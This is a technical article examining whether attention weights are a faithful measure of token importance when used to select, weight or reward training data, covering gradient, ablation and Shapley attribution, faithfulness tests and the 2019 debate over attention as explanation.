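# Attention Weights as a Measure of Importance in Building Training Data

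## What attention weights are and why pipelines treat them as importance

Attention weights are numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Each one sets how much of one piece of the text goes into the model's representation of another. Some methods for building training data also use these numbers as an importance signal, which is a score that is supposed to measure how much a word, a passage or a whole example matters. The scoring model, which supplies the score, may be the model being trained or a different one.

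Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, trace attention to machine translation, where researchers added it to recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and built a translation model, the transformer, around attention. Nearly all large language models are based on the transformer.

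### From tokens to a weighted sum

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Inside an attention head, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each visible token and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one:

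$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of position *i* on token *j*. In a model that generates text, the visible tokens are those up to and including position *i*, because a mask removes the later ones. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

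$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose three tokens are visible and their scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first product rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens lose more than half their weight even though their own dot products haven't changed, because each weight is a share of a total that includes every visible token. The weights also depend only on queries and keys, so they don't take into account the value vectors, which hold the information the head passes on.

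### Heads, layers and averaging

A transformer stacks many layers, each of which runs many attention heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention layer and stacks of six layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model by current standards, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each layer transforms every head's output with another learned matrix, sums the results, and adds that sum to the token's existing vector. A feed-forward network then alters the vector again, processing each position separately.

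Each token in a text has many attention weights. On a text of 500 tokens, each head of a text-generating model computes about 125,000 weights, and the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B compute about 128 million in total. To get one score per token, a pipeline has to reduce those 128 million weights to 500 scores, and the people who build it have to choose the layer, the heads, the kind of average and the positions to read from.

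Published methods differ in which layers, heads, and tokens they use. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the last layer, which they argue bears most on the final prediction, average over its heads, and read the weights from the final token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, also average over the last layer's heads, but read the weights from the single token in which a model names the better of two responses. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a paper on defending models against hidden triggers, averages over every head in every layer and adds up the weight each token receives. *ssToken* (2025) instead scores each response token by how much weight it *gives* to the prompt. All of these scores are called importance, but a token can score high on one and low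 on another.

In models that mask later tokens, the total weight a token receives depends partly on how early it appears in the text. The weights a token gives out sum to one, but the weights it receives have no fixed total. In a 500-token text, the first token can receive weight from all 500 positions, while the last can receive it only from itself. *ssToken* avoids summing received weights for this reason.

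Averaging over heads also affects which parts of a text appear important. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a small model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards, then listed all three of the kicker's distances. One head in layer 19 put high weight on exactly those three numbers in the report, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put high weight on parts with no evident bearing on the question. A plain average counts all such heads equally, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it can be quite an inaccurate guide to what influenced an answer.

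The choice of layer raises a different problem, because after the first layer, the vector at a token's position already contains information that attention mixed in from other positions. A last-layer weight on the position of the word "not" applies to everything the vector there represents, which may be much more or less than the word itself.

### Where a weight can enter training

Chan and colleagues divide the making of an assistant model into three rough stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but changes the data to prompts paired with suitable responses. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to lower, is

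$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Most implementations leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, and every response token counts once. An importance signal can change which examples go into the dataset, or it can give the tokens unequal coefficients, including a coefficient of zero.

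In the third stage, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. A reward model learns from many pairs to give any response a single quality score *r*. Its training assumes that, for a prompt $x$, people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Each response gets only one score, after it is complete. A response of 300 tokens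 involves 300 choices, and the score alone doesn't show how much each choice contributed. An importance signal offers a way to divide the score among them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that the best possible model under the penalised objective has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses a response's reward through the ratio between two probabilities: the one the trained model gives the response and the one a fixed reference model gives it. A leftover term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison. What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the two models. The method, DPO for short, multiplies up the probabilities of a response's tokens, so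 the logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens. Let $\rho_t$ stand for the log ratio of token *t*: the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives the token, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. The loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \Big[ \sum_{t \in y_w} \rho_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} \rho_t \Big] \Big)$$

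with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. DPO does treat *pairs* unequally: as Rafailov and colleagues show, a pair pushes harder on the model when the model currently ranks it the wrong way round. Within a response, however, each token's log ratio has a coefficient of one. Huang and colleagues object that tokens differ in how much they contribute to a response's quality, and they put attention weights where the ones were.

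### What pipelines do with attention, and why

These pipelines use attention in three ways. Some use it to choose examples. *LongAttn* (2025) uses self-attention to measure how strongly the tokens in a long document depend on one another across long distances, then selects documents by that measure for training on long texts. Others use attention to weight or select tokens within an example. Chan and colleagues divide a reward among tokens, Huang and colleagues reweight the DPO loss, and *ssToken* picks the response tokens to fine-tune on. Pipelines can also use attention to make new data. They may label the passage with the most attention as the "evidence" for an answer and train another model on that label, or they may delete, mask or replace tokens according to their weights and train on the edited text.

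Much of the appeal of attention weights is that they take little extra computation. Chan and colleagues point out that the weights are mostly "already calculated during the forward pass", the single run through the network that produces the model's output. Gradient attribution, which scores a token by how fast the output changes as the token's representation shifts slightly, takes considerable extra computation and memory, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. Ablation removes tokens and measures the change in the output, so it needs a new run for every removal. Testing a 300-token response one token at a time takes 300 runs, and each further example needs its own set of runs.

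Reading attention weights adds a little overhead. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing the full table of weights, so a pipeline that needs the whole table loses some of that speed. To stay compatible with these implementations, *ssToken* limits what it reads. The method of Huang and colleagues needs two extra forward passes per example because the model judges each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. Both overheads are still small compared with the computation needed for hundreds of ablations.

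Attention weights are also never negative and sum to one, which makes it tempting to treat them as shares of importance and multiply a reward or a loss by them. Researchers encouraged this reading early on. Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. Huang and colleagues more cautiously hypothesize that when a model judges two responses, the tokens that get more attention are more important.

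### The argument in four premises

Getting from "this token has a high attention weight" to "train on this token more" takes several steps, which pipelines usually run together. Set apart, they are:

1. A high attention weight shows that the model draws on a token.
2. What the model draws on determines its output.
3. What determines the scoring model's output is what the new model should learn from.
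4. Remaining errors wash out in training.

The argument needs all four premises, but a pipeline might work even if they are false. Uneven weights of any kind could happen to help, or a filter could remove bad documents for reasons unrelated to attention. So if a pipeline gets better benchmark scores than a uniform control, a comparison run that gives every token or example the same weight, that is weak evidence for the premises. A shuffled control, which randomly reassigns the same weights, comes closer to testing whether their placement helped.

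That a model draws on the tokens it weights highly looks almost true by definition, given the formula for a head's output. But the weight is only one factor in what a token adds. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a token's share of an attention output as a product of three:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

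Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and $o_i$ is the output. The second factor compares their lengths, and the third, their cosine, measures how closely their directions match. A token with a weight of 0.6, a value vector one tenth as long as the output, and a cosine of 0.5 has a share of 0.03. A token with a weight of 0.1, a value vector three times as long as the output, and a cosine of 0.9 has a share of 0.27, nine times as much. Shares can be negative when a value vector points against the output. The difference between weight and share matters in practice because language models often give the first token a large weight regardless of its meaning, a pattern known as the attention sink.

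Whether a token that one head draws on determines the output depends on the whole network. Other heads may supply the same information, the feed-forward networks may transform it beyond recognition, and later layers may not use it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a token influences a model when removing it would substantially change what the model generates. By that definition, a model can draw on a token that has little influence. For example, if a document gives a date twice and the model draws on both mentions, deleting either one may not change the output.

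Better interpretability cannot settle whether a new model should learn from whatever drives the scoring model, because that depends on the goals of training. Suppose a reward model overrates responses with a courteous opening. A perfect explanation of its scores would identify the opening as important, and a pipeline that relied on this explanation would train the new model most heavily on the opening. Using gradients or ablation instead of attention would not solve this problem.

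If a scoring model overrates tokens at random, the errors partly cancel over thousands of examples, but if it overrates the same kind of token every time, more data repeats the error. Separately, Chan and colleagues prove that, under their own method, a model that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one, but the proof concerns the best possible model, and a real training run stops well short of that.

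## What "important" can mean, and when a measure is faithful

To test whether attention weights show what determines a model's output, researchers need to compare them with another measure of importance. The available measures define importance differently. A word may be important because changing it slightly would shift the output, because deleting it would shift the output, because it is enough to produce the output alone, or because a human reader would point to it.

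### Sensitivity to small changes

Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as the log-probability of the answer it gave. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token *i*, which is the vector that represents the token as it enters the model. Gradient attribution starts from the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. An embedding has many coordinates and the gradient has one entry for each, so most methods combine the entries into one score per token, as *Noiser* (2025), a paper on attribution for language models, points out. One option is the gradient's length:

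$$g_i = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\|$$

A length is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. Gradient times input, which *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses as a baseline for language models, keeps the sign. It multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$h_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

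Both scores describe the model only at the exact input. Suppose the output is $\sigma(10x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is a single feature equal to 1. The output is almost exactly 1, and the curve is nearly flat there. The gradient is therefore only about 0.0005, even though setting $x$ to zero would cut the output to 0.5. In this situation, called saturation, the feature has such a strong effect that a small change to it barely affects the output.

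Integrated gradients get around saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path to the real input from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For a single baseline, the formula in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, comes to

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

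With a baseline of zero, the saturated feature gets a score of 0.5, which is the whole difference it makes. But the score depends on the baseline, and it isn't obvious which vector should represent the absence of a word.

### The effect of removal

The simplest form of ablation is leave-one-out, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token *i*:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means the token raised the output, and a negative one means the token lowered it. Redundant tokens, such as two mentions of the same date, can each score zero.

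Removing random groups of tokens exposes such pairs, because some of the groups contain both mentions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a standard procedure. Draw *m* random vectors $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(m)}$ of zeros and ones, in which each token has an even chance of staying (one) or going (zero). Run the model on each reduced input, and write $f(v)$ for its output. Then find the scores whose sums best predict those outputs, for example by least squares:

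$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( f(v^{(j)}) - \sum_i w_i v_i^{(j)} \Big)^2$$

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every order in which the tokens could arrive. For a set $N$ of *n* tokens, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \Big]$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding token *i* to the tokens in $S$. If the output is 1 when the input contains the date at least once and 0 otherwise, each of the two mentions gets a Shapley value of one half. The scores always add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on an empty one. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset, which takes more than a million runs for 20 tokens, so in practice researchers approximate them.

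### What a part can do alone

Sufficiency reverses the removal test: keep only the chosen tokens $r$ and delete the rest. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give the standard formula alongside its counterpart, comprehensiveness, which deletes the chosen tokens and keeps the others. With $f$ as the probability of the class in question,

$$\text{Suff} = f(x) - f(r), \qquad \text{Comp} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

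A good choice of $r$ makes the first number small and the second large, but a choice can meet one condition without meeting the other. In a review that calls a meal "not good", for example, deleting "not" would probably reverse a sentiment classifier's prediction, but "not" alone would give the classifier very little information.

### Faithful and plausible

One can also ask people to mark the words that matter and count how many of a method's *k* highest-scoring tokens, $T_k$, are in the set $H$ that they marked:

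$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|T_k \cap H|}{k}$$

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human labels.

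Researchers still confuse what a model uses with what a person would consider relevant. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, try to make attention a faithful explanation, but they count it as faithful if it puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would call relevant. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise bad reviews by the name of one restaurant. Attention on that name would correctly show what the model uses, but it would be unfaithful by this definition.

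The distinction matters for training data too. If the aim is to label the passage that a reader would accept as evidence, the labels need to be plausible, and people can check that. But then the reason to trust the labels is that people checked them, and the model's attention to the passage adds no further support.

### Three tokens, five scores

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. An attention head sees three tokens with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Real value vectors have many coordinates, but here each is a single number: 0.05, 2.0 and −3.0. The output is

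$$0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 2.0 + 0.10 \times (-3.0) = 0.135$$

We now delete each token in turn and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, as the softmax would. The output is 0.333 without the first token, −0.331 without the second, and 0.483 without the third. The table gives the resulting scores, with the output of an empty input set to zero for the Shapley value.

| Measure | First token | Second token | Third token |
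|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times value | 0.035 | 0.400 | −0.300 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −0.198 | 0.466 | −0.348 |
| Output with this token alone | 0.05 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.143 | 1.450 | −1.457 |

The first token gets 70% of the attention but has the smallest leave-one-out effect. The first and third tokens both lower the output. The third does so because its value is negative. The first has a small positive value, but it takes up most of the weight and so dilutes the second token's much larger value.

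If the attention weights stay fixed, a token's weight is the rate at which the head's output changes as that token's value changes. The weight is therefore a gradient, and it measures the output's sensitivity to the value. To get the token's contribution to the output, the weight must also be multiplied by the value.

The other measures also differ from one another. The first token lowers the output according to leave-one-out but raises it according to its Shapley value. The leave-one-out result also depends on how the token is deleted. The output rises if the remaining weights are rescaled, but falls by 0.035 if the token's contribution is set to zero and the other weights are left unchanged. By sufficiency, the token with the largest attention weight is the most important, because the first token alone gives 0.05, which is closer to the full output of 0.135 than what either of the other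 tokens gives alone.

Attention weights are never negative, so their sign cannot show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell, as a positive score implies. Confidence rose in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, these rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign reduced them to 16%, 18% and 27%, so the missing sign explains much, but not all, of the failure.

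In one of their examples, the model classified a review as negative although it mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention can only give both phrases positive scores. The review and news classifiers were small recurrent and convolutional networks with attention added, so the exact rates may not carry over to large language models, though Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers.

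### Two tests for language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution methods for language models with two tests, both of which rest on removal. The top-*k* drop deletes the *k* tokens that a method scores highest and measures how much less likely the model becomes to generate the same response $Y$ to the input $X$:

$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{\setminus \text{top-}k})$$

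The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, covers all the tokens. For each of many random ablations $v^{(j)}$, it adds up the scores $s_i$ of the tokens that remain and treats the sum as a prediction. It then compares the predictions with the actual probabilities of generating the response, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated:

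$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(v^{(j)}) \big\}_{j=1}^{m}, \ \big\{ \textstyle\sum_i s_i v_i^{(j)} \big\}_{j=1}^{m} \Big)$$

In the three-token example, there are six ways to keep one or two tokens. Across these, the attention weights have a rank correlation of 0.20 with the actual outputs, while gradient times value and leave-one-out both reach 0.94. Deleting the token ranked highest by attention raises the output by 0.198, while deleting the token ranked highest by leave-one-out lowers it by 0.466.

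The two tests suit different pipelines. A good top-*k* drop is what matters for a pipeline that selects a few tokens and ignores the rest. If a pipeline multiplies a loss by every token's score, all the scores need to be right, which is closer to what the LDS checks. But the LDS depends only on order, so a method could exaggerate every difference tenfold and get the same result. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to six models, averaging the squared error between predicted and actual changes. This average is sensitive to scale, and its values mean little except in comparisons under the same set-up.

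Adding scores together also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind much of the work on heat-maps. When either of two mentions of a date is enough for a model, no pair of fixed scores adds up correctly in every case.

### Problems with the yardsticks

A text with words missing is often unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that when researchers replace tokens with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs, and may not show what the tokens contributed. This problem especially affects the LDS, because each random ablation in the usual set-up removes about half the tokens. Madsen and colleagues avoid it by training a model, Steerling-8B, on partly masked text,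 so that masked words are familiar inputs. Pipelines that use an ordinary scoring model can't do this.

Gradients do poorly on some removal tests. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 cases in which a language model had made an error, and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. Two methods based on relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and splits it up at every layer, succeeded in all 60 cases and needed to mask about two tokens on average, while the plain gradient failed in some of them. Other methods do worse when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its own method with attention, gradient and other baselines on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the baselines got much worse on film reviews, where many words each carry a little of the sentiment.

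Attribution methods can also be biased towards certain positions or tokens. Kamp and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no word or position carried any information. The models performed at chance level, and an unbiased method should have spread its top scores evenly. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Since the methods differed on the same model, at least some of the bias must come from the methods. This complicates comparisons with attention because of the attention sink on the first token. If a gradient score also favours the start, the two could agree for reasons unrelated to what the model uses.

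The disagreement is large. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied six gradient and perturbation methods to a news classifier and compared the scores they gave each word. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of random perturbations, agreed more closely with them, at 0.4 to 0.6. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

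These numbers weaken a popular argument against attention. The first critics used it in 2019, when they objected that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients or leave-one-out. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports the objection that such a comparison is a valid test only if the other method is nearly ideal. A low correlation shows that at least one of the two methods misidentifies what the model uses, or that they measure different things.

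The scoring rules for these comparisons can also mislead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 17 with last-layer attention. Random scores then got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.052 for attention and about 0.09 for the standard gradient methods, mostly because the model had more text.

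Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, and reran the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. On sufficiency, last-layer attention now beat random scores on both models, 0.493 to 0.427 and 0.461 to 0.365. When the test removed the high-scoring words instead, attention was about level with random, at 0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other. No method won on both tests. Gradient-based methods had the highest average sufficiency, while Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, came first on removal. On the model where random scored 0.499, the removal scores ranged only from 0.490 to 0.520, so the order of the methods there means little.

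### Limits that better methods cannot remove

Some of this disagreement has mathematical causes. Bilodeau and colleagues consider using a feature's score to infer how the model behaves near a given input, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. They study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

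For such methods, they prove that no test based on the scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing, provided the model class is moderately rich, as neural networks are. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, because one can adjust the model far from the input, where the baseline lies, until it has that score. Two models can therefore have identical scores while one output rises and the other falls.

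The theorem describes a worst case, and these methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular and three image datasets, and found SHAP and integrated gradients close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. The study included no experiments on language models. The theorem also concerns behaviour close to the input, so it doesn't show that Shapley values misdescribe the effect of deleting a word. It doesn't cover attention weights directly either, because they sum to one whatever the output is. But it does rule out treating a Shapley-based score as the ground truth about a model and judging attention against it.

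*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring words often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. A faithful ranking must then put a different word first for each model, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and a method that leaves the pair unranked is incomplete. In a training pipeline, retraining the scoring model could therefore change which of two related words gets the weight, with no change in the model's accuracy.

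### What "unfaithful" can still mean

Jacovi and Goldberg expected counterexamples to be found for every method, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which judgments of a method can vary with the task and the model.

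Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that makes the degrees explicit. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Few ordinary language models meet the last condition for deleted words, but the rest of the definition is usable without it. "Attention is unfaithful" then becomes the testable claim that, on a given model and output, attention weights predict the effect of deleting tokens no better than random scores do, or much worse than another low-compute method does. The claim is stronger if it holds under several interventions with different flaws, such as deleting words, masking them and replacing them with likely alternatives.

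Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that one should define the task first and then query the model directly. By their estimate, finding out whether a model is sensitive to any of just ten features could take about 20,000 evaluations. Defining the task requires no evaluations, and it distinguishes pipelines that otherwise look alike. A pipeline that keeps the most attended tokens and discards the rest depends on sufficiency, where attention beat random scores in Huang and Chan's tests. A pipeline that divides a reward in proportion to attention depends on how much each token contributed and in which direction. There, attention did about as well as chance, and it cannot represent direction.

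## The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019 several research groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and reached different conclusions. Their experiments bear on the first two premises, that a model draws on the tokens it weights highly and that what it draws on determines its output. Most of the experiments used small text classifiers, which are simpler than today's language models.

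### The models in the early experiments

The typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text both forwards and backwards and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state $h_i$. A single attention layer sits on top. It gives each hidden state a weight and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

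Here $\theta$ denotes the final layer's learned parameters. This model has only one weight per word, so there is no need to choose a head or layer. But the encoder, the part of the network below the attention layer, has already mixed information from different words, much as the lower layers of a transformer do.

### Agreement with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs to classify texts, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test example, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient, and by leave-one-out effect. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also trained models with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

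The table gives the average τ between attention and the other measure. For datasets with several classes, the row shows the value for the first class, and the values for the other classes differ from it by at most 0.11.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
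| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| News, world or business | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Synthetic stories (bAbI), one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
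| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Agreement was weak with the BiLSTM and much stronger with the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because it computes attention over hidden states that any word may have influenced. The heat-map, however, shows the weights as if they belonged to the original words. If they were right, the result counts against the first premise, because the model's use of the hidden state at a position doesn't show that it uses the word there.

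Critics cited by Chaszczewicz objected that a low correlation with attention may reflect a flaw in the other measure. Jain and Wallace had not claimed that gradients were the ground truth. They pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average, except on sentence pairs. This supports their argument, but some agreement is to be expected because both measures describe what happens when the input changes.

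Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally. In a hospital note of 2,000 words, the order of the unimportant words can outweigh any agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also have lowered the other correlations, such as those for the simple encoder. They conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. That agreement would be enough for a pipeline that keeps only those words.

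### Different weights, same prediction

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each example's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many examples the output barely changed, even when one word originally had a large weight.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. For many examples, the divergence came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". The adversarial weights moved it to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. Shuffling the weights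 changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

These results challenge the second premise. The model may well draw on "waste", but that word can't determine the output if drawing on "was" gives the same answer. There were exceptions, such as when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of the disease.

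In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead searched for adversarial weights separately for each example, so no model had produced them. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found its success unsurprising. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention might offer one explanation among several.

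They then tried a harder version of the test, in which a single adversarial model had to work for a whole dataset. They trained it to copy the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original weights:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original model's, $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards the adversary for attention weights that diverge from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that reward.

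Wiegreffe and Pinter found such adversaries on four datasets. Each model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was within 0.01 of the original, while the average divergence of its weights was between 0.41 and 0.51. Greater divergence sometimes lowered F1. On the diabetes notes, a divergence of 0.65 brought it down from 0.775 to 0.690, while on IMDB a divergence of 0.62 did not reduce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the search on individual examples had suggested.

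### How many weights have to go

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero instead of moving them, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. This removed hidden states but left the words in place, so they could test the second premise separately from the first by examining how much the prediction depends on a hidden state that the attention layer draws on heavily.

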